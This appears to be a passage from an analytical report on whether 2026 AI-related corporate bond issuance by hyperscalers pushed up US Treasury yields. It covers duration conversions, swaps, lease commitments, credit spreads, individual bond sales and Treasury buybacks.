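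The currency of the bonds also matters, because a euro bond probably affects Treasuries less than a dollar bond does. It competes first with German or French government debt, though it can still affect Treasuries because large investors move money between countries. Goldman's worldwide total in early August was $62 billion higher than Vanguard's at the end of July. If that gap consists of bonds in currencies other than the dollar, they made up almost a third of the hyperscalers' borrowing. Karoui's Pimco commentary, *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, lists very long hyperscaler bonds in euros, sterling, Canadian dollars, yen and Swiss francs. In February Alphabet sold a sterling bond that matures in a hundred years. Dina (2026) reported in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe* that the companies were crowding into European bond markets by July.

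### Why long bonds count for more

Hyperscalers have sold unusually long bonds, which carry more interest-rate risk than shorter ones, a difference that dollar totals don't show. Karoui found that by 27 May they had sold about $21 billion of 10-year dollar bonds, 13% of all investment-grade issuance at that maturity, and about $32 billion of 30-year bonds, more than 30% of the total at that maturity. Among other companies, 30-year bonds had fallen to less than 10% of issuance, the lowest share in several years, so some of the hyperscalers' long bonds filled a gap that other borrowers had left. Ablon remembers clients waiting for 30-year bonds because companies were selling so few.

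Traders put different maturities on the same scale by converting them to 10-year equivalents. They ask how many 10-year bonds would lose as much money as the bond in question if yields rose slightly. The calculation uses duration. For a bond that pays interest once a year and trades at its face value with a 5% yield, duration is

10-year bond: (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰)/0.05 ≈ 7.7

30-year bond: (1 − 1.05⁻³⁰)/0.05 ≈ 15.4.

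If yields rise by one basis point, $1 billion of the 10-year bonds loses about $770,000 and $1 billion of the 30-year bonds loses about $1.54 million. The 30-year bonds therefore count as

$1 billion × 15.4/7.7 = $2 billion in 10-year equivalents.

On this scale, the hyperscalers' $32 billion of 30-year bonds counts as $64 billion and accounts for three-quarters of the interest-rate risk in the two maturities combined. A 100-year bond at the same yield would count for only about 2.6 times its face value, because a payment due in 80 or 90 years is worth very little today.

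### 68% or one-eighth?

Two estimates in 10-year equivalents appear to contradict each other. Cembalest converts the long-term part of his $320 billion into about $303 billion and finds that this equals 68% of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing so far in 2026. In February, Dallas Fed economists De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls wrote in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates* that AI bonds would supply only about an eighth as much duration as the Treasury over the year. They started from Wall Street forecasts of $300 billion in AI-related investment-grade bonds and converted them into as much as $360 billion of 10-year equivalents.

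The two AI totals are similar, so the disagreement must come from the Treasury side:

JPMorgan: $303 billion / 0.68 ≈ $446 billion

Dallas Fed: $360 billion / 0.125 ≈ $2.9 trillion

JPMorgan probably counts only borrowing that adds to the government's debt, while the Dallas Fed probably counts all Treasury issuance, including bonds that replace maturing ones. JPMorgan's $446 billion is 23% of eight months of the Dallas Fed's yearly total, or about $1.9 trillion. New borrowing was also 23% of the August sale of notes and bonds, at $29 billion of $125 billion. One sale can't represent a whole year, but the match fits this explanation and suggests that the two estimates describe the same market.

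JPMorgan's comparison is fairer for judging new demands on investors because it sets new borrowing against new borrowing. AI companies issued about 40% of the combined $749 billion in new long-term debt, or 68% as much as the Treasury. The summary at the top of Tiarsmith's article describes them as "absorbing" 68% of new Treasury borrowing, but they don't take money out of Treasury sales. If a third of JPMorgan's total for AI companies was in other currencies, the figure for dollar debt would drop from 68% to about 45%.

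Technology companies can account for a large share of new borrowing without causing an equally large share of any rise in yields. Yields have to be high enough for investors to keep holding the existing $32 trillion of Treasuries, and those investors respond to inflation and the Fed as well as to new supply.

AI borrowing has grown since February. Applying the Dallas Fed's conversion to Bloomberg's $368 billion gives about $440 billion of 10-year equivalents, or 15% of the Dallas Fed's yearly Treasury total. Bloomberg's count includes some high-yield bonds that probably have shorter maturities, but Ramaswamy gave Reuters the same percentage.

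### How swaps add interest-rate risk

The Dallas Fed study also describes AI borrowing that adds to long-term interest-rate risk without adding any long-term bonds. Data center developers often borrow from private lenders, who prefer floating rates, which move with the market. The developers prefer fixed rates because their buildings will last for decades and their income won't rise and fall with interest rates. An interest-rate swap lets the developer pay a fixed rate while the lender receives a floating one.

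Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion at a short-term market rate plus 3%. It then agrees with a bank to pay a fixed 4.5% and receive the market rate. If the market rate is 4%, the developer pays 7% to its lender and 4.5% to the bank, and gets 4% back, for a total cost of 7.5%. If the market rate rises to 6%, the developer pays 9% and 4.5% and gets 6% back, so its total cost is still 7.5%.

The bank now receives a fixed rate and, like a bond investor, loses money when rates rise. It will usually pass on that risk, for instance by selling Treasuries, and investors then bear about as much extra risk as if the developer had sold a fixed-rate bond. The study's estimate of $50 billion for such swaps in late 2025 relies on conversations with market participants, so it is much less certain than a count of bonds.

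AI borrowing can also add to the interest-rate risk investors hold by displacing banks from the bond market. When a bank sells a 10-year fixed-rate bond, it typically uses a swap to turn its payments into floating ones. The bond's buyer takes on interest-rate risk, but the dealer on the other side of the swap takes a similar amount from Treasury investors, so the total hardly changes. A hyperscaler that sells the same bond usually keeps the fixed rate, so if it replaces the bank, investors have to hold more interest-rate risk even though the number of bonds is the same.

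The signs of such a shift are inconclusive. By October, financial companies' share of US corporate bond sales had fallen to its lowest in at least a decade, according to Wallstreetcn, but it would also have fallen if they had sold as many bonds as before while the technology companies sold more.

De Vere and his co-authors looked for signs of the swaps in market prices. New Treasury bonds make Treasuries cheaper relative to swaps, whereas developers' swaps should make them more expensive. Both should raise 30-year yields relative to 10-year yields. They found that the gap between those yields had become more sensitive to the term premium but that, on two of their three measures, the price of 30-year Treasuries relative to swaps had not. One would expect this pattern if AI borrowers were using many swaps, but the study doesn't estimate how far the swaps moved yields.

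### Leases, orders and guarantees

A hyperscaler can also get a new data center without borrowing itself. Suppose Microsoft signs a 15-year lease on a building that doesn't exist yet, and the developer uses the lease to borrow $10 billion for construction. Savers have to provide $10 billion, just as they would if Microsoft had sold bonds, but that borrowing isn't included in a count of hyperscalers' bonds. A broader count may include the developer's debt, unless it came from a private lender. In the BIS bulletin *Building AI on credit*, Eren (2026) finds that a rising share of AI spending relies on long-term debt and complex arrangements that don't appear on companies' balance sheets.

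The Fed's November report counted more than $3 trillion of such promises by Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion was for leases that had not started, and at least $2 trillion was for guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer has to pay for goods or capacity whether or not it uses them. The seven companies' ordinary debt was around $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that this debt had passed that level by midyear, though Fed governor Michael Barr said in November only that he expected it to do so before the end of the year.

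The $3 trillion is a maximum that adds up future payments without discounting them, and the Fed warns against comparing it directly with debt. A 15-year lease at $100 million a year counts as $1.5 billion, but at a 5% interest rate those payments are worth about $1.04 billion today. Some payments may never come due. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from company filings and found that guarantees for other companies made up about 4%. The rest was mostly the seven companies' own leases and orders. Nvidia's largest guarantee, worth up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, pays out only if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay, and it shrinks over 20 years.

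Leases appear to have been growing about as fast as bonds, based on Moody's figures. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that the five largest hyperscalers had $969 billion of data center lease commitments at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that had not started. Ma reported that by July Moody's put off-balance-sheet deals at $1.2 trillion. If the two figures measure the same thing, commitments grew by about $230 billion in roughly the time it took the hyperscalers to sell $200 billion of bonds. The Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* got a higher total of $1.65 trillion for five companies, partly because it also included long-term orders for chips and servers.

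Adding these promises to Wood's $223 billion would be a mistake. A developer may already have borrowed against a lease, so adding the lease to the developer's debt would count the same building twice. An order for chips requires no borrowing until the bill arrives, and the buyer may then pay in cash. A bank credit line likewise becomes debt only when the company draws on it. Amazon arranged one for $80 billion in early November, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд* (2026). It may well draw on the line, since in the third quarter it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment while its operations brought in $42.4 billion.

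The spending commitments matter more for future borrowing, because a company that has already signed contracts for chips and buildings can't cut its spending much when interest rates rise. If its cash falls short, it has to keep borrowing at the higher rates.

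## What bond prices and yields show about competition for capital

There is fairly good evidence that the hyperscalers' heavy bond sales have raised their own borrowing costs, but much weaker evidence that those sales have raised the government's. AI investment as a whole may have pushed up real yields, but most of that increase would have happened even if the companies had paid in cash. Economists also can't easily separate the effect of AI investment from those of the Fed, the federal deficit and the Iran war.

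### What drove the 10-year yield

Several things can raise a Treasury yield, and each tends to leave a different pattern in market prices.

| Cause | Expected inflation | Real yields | Hyperscalers' credit spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of inflation | Higher | Little changed | Little changed |
| A stricter Fed | Steady or lower | Higher, especially on short bonds | Little changed |
| More government bonds | Mostly steady | Higher, especially on long bonds | Steady or narrower |
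| More hyperscaler bonds | Mostly steady | Higher, especially on long bonds | Steady or wider |
| More AI investment, however companies pay for it | Mostly steady | Higher on most bonds | Could go either way |

The 10-year yield rose by about 51 basis points between 27 February, the last business day before the war, and 27 May. Karoui, a strategist at Pimco, broke down the rise using a model by the economists Christensen and Rudebusch that estimates how investors expect short-term rates to change. He attributed 38 basis points to higher expected rates and 13 to a higher term premium.

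A glut of bonds should have produced roughly the opposite split. When Plante and colleagues measured the effect of federal debt, about three-quarters of it came through the term premium, which supplied only a quarter of the rise here. Suppose AI bonds work like federal debt and caused the whole increase in the term premium. Their total effect would then be

13/0.75 ≈ 17 basis points,

or a third of the rise. The true figure is probably much lower, because the deficit and the war also gave investors reasons to want more compensation for holding long bonds.

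The decomposition starts after the hyperscalers' borrowing had already sped up in late 2025, and ends almost three months before the 30-year yield reached its August high. It covers 10-year bonds, although the hyperscalers had sold more 30-year ones. AI may also account for some of the 38 points from expected rates, since investors who think the boom has raised the neutral rate will expect the Fed to keep its own rate higher.

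Karoui also notes that the average duration of two large bond indexes was well below its peak after the pandemic, which he takes as a sign that the surge in long-term bonds had not fully arrived. This is weaker evidence than the decomposition because investors have to bear the total interest-rate risk in the market, which can grow even as average duration falls if borrowers also sell a lot of short bonds.

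### Real yields and expected inflation

Jonathan Hill, head of US inflation strategy at Barclays, noticed in June that real yields had risen while long-term inflation expectations stayed fairly contained, according to BNN Bloomberg. He considered this consistent with an AI investment boom that raises demand for capital now and may ease inflation later.

Suppose a 10-year yield of 4.5% consists of a real yield of 2.25% and expected inflation of 2.25%. If lenders begin to expect inflation of 2.75%, they will want about 5%. The borrower pays more dollars, but each dollar is worth less, so the real cost of the loan stays the same. If new borrowers compete for the same savings instead, the yield may also reach 5%, but the real yield rises to 2.75% and the loan costs more in goods and services. The observed rise looked more like this second case. In early August the 10-year yield was about 4.67%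 and the real yield 2.41%, so expected inflation accounted for roughly 2.3 points, while consumer prices were rising 3.4% a year.

The pattern therefore fits Wood's funding channel better than an inflation scare, but it doesn't rule out his resource channel. If AI added 0.4 percentage points to inflation for two years and then stopped, average inflation over ten years would be only 0.08 points higher, which is too small a change to notice in the price of a 10-year bond.

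A credible central bank can produce the same pattern even if AI has no effect. If oil pushes up prices and investors trust the Fed to respond, they will expect higher real short-term rates and little lasting inflation. This fits Pimco's finding that expected rates drove most of the rise. Hill himself also blamed government borrowing. Higher yields raise the government's interest bill, which can force it to borrow more and push yields up again.

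Yields had also risen abroad. During a surge in energy prices in July, the German 10-year yield hit its highest level since 2011, and British government yields had their longest run above 5% in almost two decades, debtserious reported in *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*. The hyperscalers have borrowed much less in euros and pounds than in dollars, so a local glut of their bonds can't explain these moves. Higher energy prices are a more likely cause. But a worldwide shortage of savings could also raise yields everywhere, and AI spending would be contributing to it.

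According to 钛媒体's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应*, Karoui accepted in September that the AI spending boom may be raising real interest rates by increasing investment relative to saving. But he found little support for the narrower claim that AI bonds were directly crowding out Treasuries.

Others also expect AI to raise real rates. According to a Reuters columnist, Barclays and the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, both concluded that an AI boom should raise the neutral rate. Those conclusions rest mainly on economic reasoning, whereas Pimco's own study of AI model releases found that real rates fell on the release days. If the reasoning is right, Wood may be correct that AI is bad for Treasuries, but investors should care more about how much the companies plan to spend than about his $223 billion figure.

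### AI or the deficit?

The economist Robin Brooks thinks the government is mainly responsible for pushing up yields. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, published in August, Brooks (2026) compared saving with investment in each part of the US economy. A sector that invests more than it saves has to draw on the savings of others, which economists call dissaving. Brooks found that corporate dissaving was far below its level in the technology bubble of the early 2000s, while the government's was large by historical standards.

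The comparison is useful because it includes every way of raising money, which avoids arguments about which bonds to count. But it would miss much of the crowding out it is supposed to detect. If hyperscalers borrow $100 billion and higher interest rates lead other companies to drop $75 billion of projects, corporate dissaving rises by at most $25 billion. American companies outside AI have been investing less, though high interest rates are only one possible reason.

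*Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) reports that *FT Alphaville* measured bond supply by duration rather than dollar value. The blog found that hyperscalers accounted for about half of the increase in the supply of long-term interest-rate risk so far in 2026, compared with the same period of 2025. It still concluded that hyperscalers were too small to explain the rise in yields, because the Treasury market was growing faster than the corporate bond market.

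Half of the increase still counts in Wood's favor. Bond prices respond to news, and investors had known about the large federal deficits for years, whereas the hyperscalers' borrowing kept exceeding forecasts. Brooks would reply that a government's debt can worry investors more as it grows, even if every deficit matches forecasts. The amounts of new debt alone can't settle this disagreement.

### Three readings of credit spreads

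Wood pointed to wider credit spreads as a sign that hyperscalers were competing with the government for capital. *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), by the index provider MSCI, argues that wider spreads weaken that competition. Ed Yardeni, head of a Wall Street research firm, thinks spreads have barely widened and Treasury yields have risen instead.

Part of the disagreement is about how investors behave. Suppose new bond sales raise the hyperscalers' own yields by 20 basis points:

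- If investors treat the bonds as perfect substitutes for Treasuries, Treasury yields rise by 20 points too and the spread stays the same.
- If investors never switch between them, Treasury yields don't move and the spread widens by 20 points.
- If investors switch to some extent, Treasury yields might rise by 10 points and the spread widen by 10.

MSCI is therefore right about the direction. A wider spread measures the part of the pressure that did not reach Treasuries, so it can't prove Wood's claim that the pressure did reach them. It doesn't disprove the claim either, because in the last case both the government and the companies pay more to borrow. MSCI similarly concedes that the amount of AI debt could still raise all yields.

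Yardeni's argument has a different weakness because his evidence also fits other explanations. In a note described in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026), he observed that companies with good credit ratings had sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds by the end of July, 27% more than a year earlier. That much supply would normally widen spreads over Treasuries. Spreads hardly moved, so he concluded that Treasury yields "had to rise to clear the market." But spreads would also have held steady while Treasury yields rose if the Fed or the deficit had pushed up all yields and the company bonds had no effect.

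High Treasury yields may explain the narrow spreads, rather than the reverse. Karoui says that high Treasury yields attract buyers to long company bonds because many of them care about the total yield, not just the spread. Strong demand from these buyers would keep spreads narrow even as supply grew.

Yardeni's better evidence is that private foreign investors made larger net purchases of US corporate bonds than of Treasuries over the past year. The corporate bonds may have drawn them away from Treasuries, or they may have been avoiding Treasuries for other reasons. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) notes, for example, that Japanese investors can now earn attractive yields at home. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) says the corporate market isn't deep enough for investors to switch out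 of Treasuries entirely.

How much spreads have widened depends on the starting date. Wood's 13 to 16 basis points cover the period since early June, while TwentyFour found around 30 points over the year. The 30-year Treasury yield had risen by roughly 40 points over the same period. If the spread on 30-year hyperscaler bonds widened by TwentyFour's average, the companies' cost of borrowing for 30 years went up by about

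40 + 30 = 70 basis points,

and the spread accounts for more than 40% of that. Yardeni was too quick to dismiss it.

A corporate bond's spread also depends on the benchmark. Yardeni compares company bonds with Treasuries, whereas MSCI compares them with interest-rate swaps. Karoui's *Rich Spreads, Cheap Treasuries, and an Incomplete Explanation* shows that Treasury yields have lately been unusually high relative to swap rates. For example, a company that pays 5.5% when the Treasury yield is 4.9% and the swap rate is 4.5% has a spread of 60 basis points over Treasuries and 100 over swaps. If extra government debt then lifts the Treasury yield to 5%, the spread over Treasuries shrinks to 50 basis points, even though the company still pays 5.5%.

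This helps explain why corporate spreads look so narrow by historical standards. It probably doesn't explain recent changes, because Karoui found almost no relationship between monthly moves in corporate spreads and monthly moves in the gap between swaps and Treasuries. But the gap itself points toward government borrowing, because data center developers' swaps should have made it smaller.

Spreads on other companies' bonds are a simpler test. Those companies sell to the same investors as the hyperscalers, so competition for capital should raise their borrowing costs before the Treasury's. According to a Pimco commentary on Advisor Perspectives, AI borrowers had supplied nearly a quarter of the year's dollar bonds from nonfinancial companies, yet other companies' spreads had not widened meaningfully. Pimco concluded that the pressure was falling mainly on the AI borrowers' own bonds. This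 evidence is weaker because other companies also cut back on 30-year bonds, which makes those bonds scarcer and supports their prices.

Investors can also insure a company's debt with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the company defaults. Insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost about 1.5% of the insured amount a year in June, up from 0.3% a year before. MSCI reports that for most hyperscalers the price of this insurance has risen even more than bond spreads have. Some of the demand comes from banks buying swaps to stay within their limits on lending to one company, so the price overstates the fear of default. MSCI expected those limits and wider spreads to restrain future borrowing, but two months later the hyperscalers raised $50 billion in about a week.

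### The same companies in dollars and euros

A company's bond spread can widen because investors have too many of its bonds or because they trust the company less. PIMCO's *The AI Split Between US Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* (2026) separates these causes by comparing equally weighted portfolios of bonds that Amazon and Alphabet sold in dollars and in euros. Each company owes the debt in both currencies, so a loss of trust in it should hurt both sets of bonds about equally.

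Hyperscalers' dollar bonds did worse than their euro bonds. According to the copy that Advisor Perspectives (2026) published, hyperscalers' debt had grown during 2026 by $120 billion in the main dollar index and €22 billion in the euro index by early August, reaching nearly 5% of the dollar index and 1.2% of the euro one. The gap between dollar and euro spreads had narrowed a little by then but was still close to its widest in months. Pimco attributes the gap to the heavy supply of dollar bonds and to buyer fatigue.

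This is the best evidence that the quantity of AI bonds affects their price. It covers only two companies, and the dollar and euro bonds may differ in maturity, which would make them react differently to the same worry. But other measures support it. The share of the dollar market whose spreads had widened by more than 30 basis points relative to the index in two months reached its highest level since the tariff shock of April 2025, while the euro market hardly changed. Karoui also found that hyperscalers' spreads at 30 years, the maturity where they had sold the most bonds, had risen relative to their 10-year spreads.

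The gap between Amazon's dollar and euro bonds is poor evidence for an effect on Treasuries. If investors moved money easily to wherever it earned most, they would have bought the dollar bonds and sold the euro bonds until the gap closed. They did not, which suggests that many of them stick to one part of the market. Such investors are also less likely to sell Treasuries to buy Amazon's bonds.

Pension funds and insurers, however, can choose directly between the two. They need long bonds to match their future payments, and TwentyFour says they can buy a 30-year Amazon bond in place of a 30-year Treasury. Other buyers want the spread without the interest-rate risk, so they sell a Treasury as a hedge when they buy the company bond. The pressure on Treasuries falls mostly on the longest maturities, because 41% of hyperscalers' bonds mature in more than 15 years, compared with 16% for the overall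 corporate index. TwentyFour considers this pressure marginal compared with deficits and inflation.

### Alphabet's August sale

Alphabet's August bond sale looked like a direct example of crowding out. According to Richter (2026), in *One Thing Is Clear about the AI Boom*, investors placed $115 billion of orders for up to $25 billion of bonds, and news of the sale pushed the 10-year Treasury yield up about 6 basis points, to 4.67%. He argues that the bonds drew demand away from Treasuries.

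Alphabet's $25 billion offering was too small to explain the whole six-basis-point rise in the 10-year yield. It equals about 0.08% of GDP. Estimates for federal debt suggest that yields rise 2 to 5 basis points for each percentage point of GDP borrowed, which implies an increase of only 0.2 to 0.4 basis points. Investors could have reacted more strongly if they had learned from the sale that Alphabet would borrow far more in future. But they already knew it needed money, because at its last earnings call it had raised its forecast for 2026 capex to between $195 billion and $205 billion. A move of six basis points is also unremarkable for the 10-year yield, which fell by nine in a single day in October.

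Any single bond sale can coincide with other news, so Karoui's September study looked at six from the past year. He chose sales that had surprised investors, judging by unusual falls in the same companies' existing bonds around the announcement. Amazon's July sale fits that description, since TwentyFour says it surprised the market and drew relatively few orders. Karoui found little sign that the six sales affected Treasury yields, the term premium or the gap between swaps and Treasuries.

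Choosing surprises is sensible, because investors should already have adjusted prices for sales they expected. But six is a small number. If the 10-year yield usually moves by about 5 basis points in a day, chance alone would typically shift the average of six days by

5/√6 ≈ 2 basis points.

The study could therefore detect an effect as large as the one Richter suggests but not one of half a basis point per deal, which could still add up over many deals. It would also miss any increase that came when companies announced their spending plans, months before they sold the bonds.

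### October: yields fall on fears about AI

In mid-October, when the AI boom looked shaky, bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell below 80 cents on the dollar, and debt that finances large data centers also dropped sharply. The research company Gartner estimated that data center operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to earn healthy returns, against projected revenue of $3.6 trillion.

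On 15 October the 10-year Treasury yield dropped 9 basis points to 5.10% and the 30-year yield 10 points to 5.43%, according to Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. They fell even though two inflation reports had just come in higher than expected, which normally raises yields. Yardeni's explanation was that investors expected AI spending, and with it the economy, to slow down. He attributed the earlier rise in yields mostly to strong nominal GDP growth, though in August he had blamed crowding out. Both explanations for the rise can be partly true, but only crowding out depends on the bonds.

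The October fall in yields fits Wood's funding channel reasonably well. If lenders are about to stop financing data centers, fewer AI bonds will compete with Treasuries. Long yields also fell much more than the 2-year yield, which slipped only slightly, to 4.77%. Fear of recession alone would usually pull the 2-year yield down sharply, because investors would expect the Fed to cut rates. But the inflation reports may have held it up by making a cut less likely.

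Treasury yields would probably have fallen even if AI bonds had never competed with Treasuries. Investors tend to buy Treasuries for safety when shares and corporate bonds fall, and Pimco attributed the month's drop in yields to this "flight to safety." Nobody can tell from one day of trading how much of the fall came from investors seeking safety and how much from lower expected borrowing.

Yang Chen (杨) reported in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌* that by late October, bonds for Oracle's data center campus in Michigan had fallen to about 88 cents on the dollar from an issue price of 98.7 cents, and the cost of insuring Meta's debt had reached a record after Mark Zuckerberg promised to spend more.

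### November: long-term rates stay high

Technology shares sank again in early November, after the midterm elections raised fears of stricter permitting and rules for data centers. Brooks called the drop a "natural experiment" and argued that long-term yields should now fall if AI had been driving them up.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, looked at the 10-year rate that investors can lock in today for a loan that starts in ten years. Traders work it out from 10-year and 20-year yields. If those are 5% and 5.5%, and each bond makes a single payment at the end, the forward rate f solves

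(1.05)¹⁰ × (1 + f)¹⁰ = (1.055)²⁰,

which gives f ≈ 6%. The Fed's decisions over the next few years hardly affect this rate, so it's a good place to look for lasting worries about government debt. During the sell-off the 2-year and 10-year yields fell, but the forward rate did not. Brooks concluded that yields were high because of fiscal stress and not because of AI.

Brooks also checked how the 2-year yield responded to the jobs report of 6 November. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, while forecasters had expected 70,000, and the yield rose by 5 basis points, more than usual for a surprise of that size. He thought the reaction should have been smaller than usual if the economy depended on AI. This is a single observation, and it has little to do with whether AI bonds compete with Treasuries.

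The forward rate is more informative, but it isn't enough to establish his whole conclusion. It covers 2036 to 2046, when the building boom may be long over. If AI was raising the demand for savings only until about 2030, a setback would lower 2-year and 10-year yields but not the distant forward rate, which is what happened.

Bond supply is another problem with the experiment. Brooks treats this as a week when investors expected AI to need less money, but the hyperscalers raised $50 billion that same week. If most of that was bonds and the companies kept to their usual mix of maturities, close to $20 billion of it had maturities beyond 15 years. Those bonds could have kept long-term rates up while shares fell. But the 10-year yield fell despite this borrowing, so the effect of the supply can't have been very strong.

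The two episodes probably differ because the bad news was different. In October investors doubted that data centers would ever earn enough, which threatened the whole boom. In November they worried about permit problems, which mostly cause delays. According to 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026), Karoui expected construction to take longer and go less smoothly, but not shrink much. Demand for capital would then fall over the next few years and be little changed after that. The strong jobs report also pushed yields up, and the election may have changed what investors expected from the federal budget.

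Karoui also expected delays to reduce the supply of data center bonds and narrow their spreads. Bonds backed by hyperscalers' leases yielded nearly 180 basis points more than the same companies' own bonds in late September, and about 146 more on 10 November. That narrowing is consistent with investors expecting fewer data center bonds, but the gap can also narrow when investors mark down the hyperscalers' own bonds.

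### Yields after Wood's letter

Treasury yields rose considerably in the six weeks after the press reported Wood's warning. The table's starting yields are from 28 August for the 2-year and 10-year bonds and 21 August for the 30-year bond.

| Treasury bond | Late August | 15 October | Change in basis points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-year | 4.34% | 4.77% | +43 |
| 10-year | 4.73% | 5.10% | +37 |
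| 30-year | 5.27% | 5.43% | +16 |

Anyone who avoided long-term Treasuries in early September did well over this period, but the changes in yields don't match Wood's reason for avoiding them. Competition for long-term money should raise the 30-year yield the most, but that yield rose the least. The 2-year yield rose the most, which usually means investors expect stricter Fed policy. They had good reason to, since the Fed raised its rate on 16 September and inflation then came in higher than expected.

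The timing of the bond sales doesn't match the rise in yields either. Treasury yields climbed during the five weeks after the letter, when hyperscalers apparently sold very few bonds. This shows that yields can rise a lot without a rush of hyperscaler bonds. It isn't decisive, because investors may have been preparing for the wave of sales that followed, and other AI companies were still borrowing.

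The letter itself is an even less likely cause, because its argument was already well known and so gave traders little reason to change their prices. Bloomberg had reported on 17 August that many investors blamed AI borrowing for higher yields, in an article that also ran in National Mortgage News as *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026). Yardeni had made the case in his note a week later. To credit Wood with any part of the move, one would need to know when his clients received the letter, and to show either that yields jumped within minutes while no other news was coming out or that those clients sold Treasuries because of it.

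## What officials, fund managers and other analysts said

No prominent official, economist or investor seems to have responded to Wood by name. The 5paisa and Free Press Journal accounts of his September letter quote nobody disputing or endorsing it. Several people had discussed the same questions in August, and more of them supported his claim about interest rates than his claim about prices. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies were competing for capital. Neither he nor Fed chairman Kevin Warsh blamed AI for inflation.

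### The Treasury's August intervention

The 30-year Treasury yield touched 5.34% on 18 August, according to Reuters' *Treasury Secretary Bessent doubles US long-bond buybacks* (2026), even though the Treasury was buying back long-dated bonds that day. It had offered to buy $2 billion, and investors tried to sell it ten times as much, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Bessent Deploys Debt Buybacks in Sign of Concern Over Yield Rise* (2026).

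The next day the Treasury announced that it would at least double these purchases, to $4 billion or more per operation, from 9 September to 4 November. The 30-year yield dropped to about 5.18%. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that by Thursday the yield had regained half of that drop, reaching 5.24%. On Friday Euronews' *Bessent vows bigger buybacks* (2026) reported that long-term yields were higher than before the announcement. Both accounts could be right, because yields had already slipped from Tuesday's peak before the Treasury acted.

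The Treasury said it was increasing its buybacks to support trading in long bonds, where it routinely received many good offers (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Announces Increased Sizes of Nominal Long-End Liquidity Support Buybacks*, 2026). Bessent went further in an interview with CNBC (2026) on 20 August. He said that yields did not reflect the economy's fundamentals, that part of the purpose was "signaling," and that operations might exceed $4 billion. He blamed thin August trading, the Iran war and heavy corporate borrowing. His remarks strongly suggest an attempt to lower yields, and Anstey, do Rosario and colleagues (2026) noted in *Bessent becomes most interventionist Treasury chief in decades* that he was making it without a crisis or disorderly trading.

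In the same interview, a day after the buyback decision, Bessent called AI companies' borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", saying they expected such high returns that they hardly cared what interest they paid. He found it interesting that they were selling such long bonds, and said that as a chief financial officer he would think about issuing more five-year debt. He argued that AI would raise productivity and lower inflation and interest rates, so a company that borrowed for 30 years now might regret it. Mallaby, on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, described this as a suggestion that AI companies stop selling so many long-term bonds. Bessent's own words were milder, but a Treasury secretary who discusses corporate debt on television probably expects companies to listen.

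Bessent agreed with Wood that the AI build-out "is causing a short-term competition for capital," but he expected it to lower inflation later and saw no inflationary pressure except from energy. Fed economists disagree on that last point, since they found that AI had raised chip and software prices enough to affect headline inflation.

### How a buyback works

In a buyback, the Treasury buys bonds from investors before they mature and retires them. It announces a range of maturities and a maximum amount the day before, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Tentative Schedule of Treasury Buyback Operations* (2026). Dealers then have from 1:40 to 2 p.m. to offer their bonds. The Treasury chooses among the offers and may buy nothing. It mostly wants older bonds, which trade less often than new ones and are harder to sell.

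The Treasury runs a deficit, so it has to borrow to buy back bonds. If it sells $4 billion of three-month bills to buy $4 billion of 25-year bonds, it owes as much as before, but investors hold fewer bonds that would lose a lot of value if yields rose. Bessent called the idea a "Treasury twist." Dan Gottlander, a trader at Citi, told Reuters that the Treasury might pay for the purchases by issuing more bills or more 5- to 10-year debt.

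The government could also use its cash. Smith (2026), in *Quarterly Refunding Statement*, projected that the government's account at the Fed would hold $950 billion at the end of September. Rebecca Patterson, Mallaby's co-host, said Treasury staff had told journalists that using this cash was a possibility. Mallaby replied that the government would later have to refill the account by selling more bonds.

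Seven operations in long bonds remained on the schedule, so the change added at least $14 billion of purchases. That is 0.04% of the $32.2 trillion Treasury market and about 0.25% of the $5.5 trillion of outstanding 20- and 30-year bonds. It looks larger next to new supply. From August to October the Treasury planned to auction $42 billion of 20-year bonds and $69 billion of 30-year bonds, which gives

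$14 billion / ($42 billion + $69 billion) ≈ 13%.

Shah (2026), in *Hard Choices*, written for the trading firm Citadel Securities, reached the same percentage.

How far should this have moved yields? If the Treasury kept buying an extra $14 billion a quarter, it would remove $56 billion of long bonds a year, or 0.18% of GDP. At Plante and colleagues' 17 basis points per percentage point of GDP, a lasting deficit cut of that size would be worth

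0.18 × 17 ≈ 3 basis points.

The comparison overstates the buybacks in one way, because they don't reduce the debt, and understates them in another, because the bonds they remove have longer maturities than average. Even so, the 30-year yield fell by 12 basis points between Monday and Wednesday in the official daily series, several times what the purchases alone would justify.

Most of the fall must therefore have come from surprise and what investors thought Bessent might do next. Analysts at Evercore ISI, an investment bank, said he had surprised traders who were betting on higher yields, while few people were trading. Those traders had to buy bonds to close their bets, which pushed yields down further, but only until they had finished buying.

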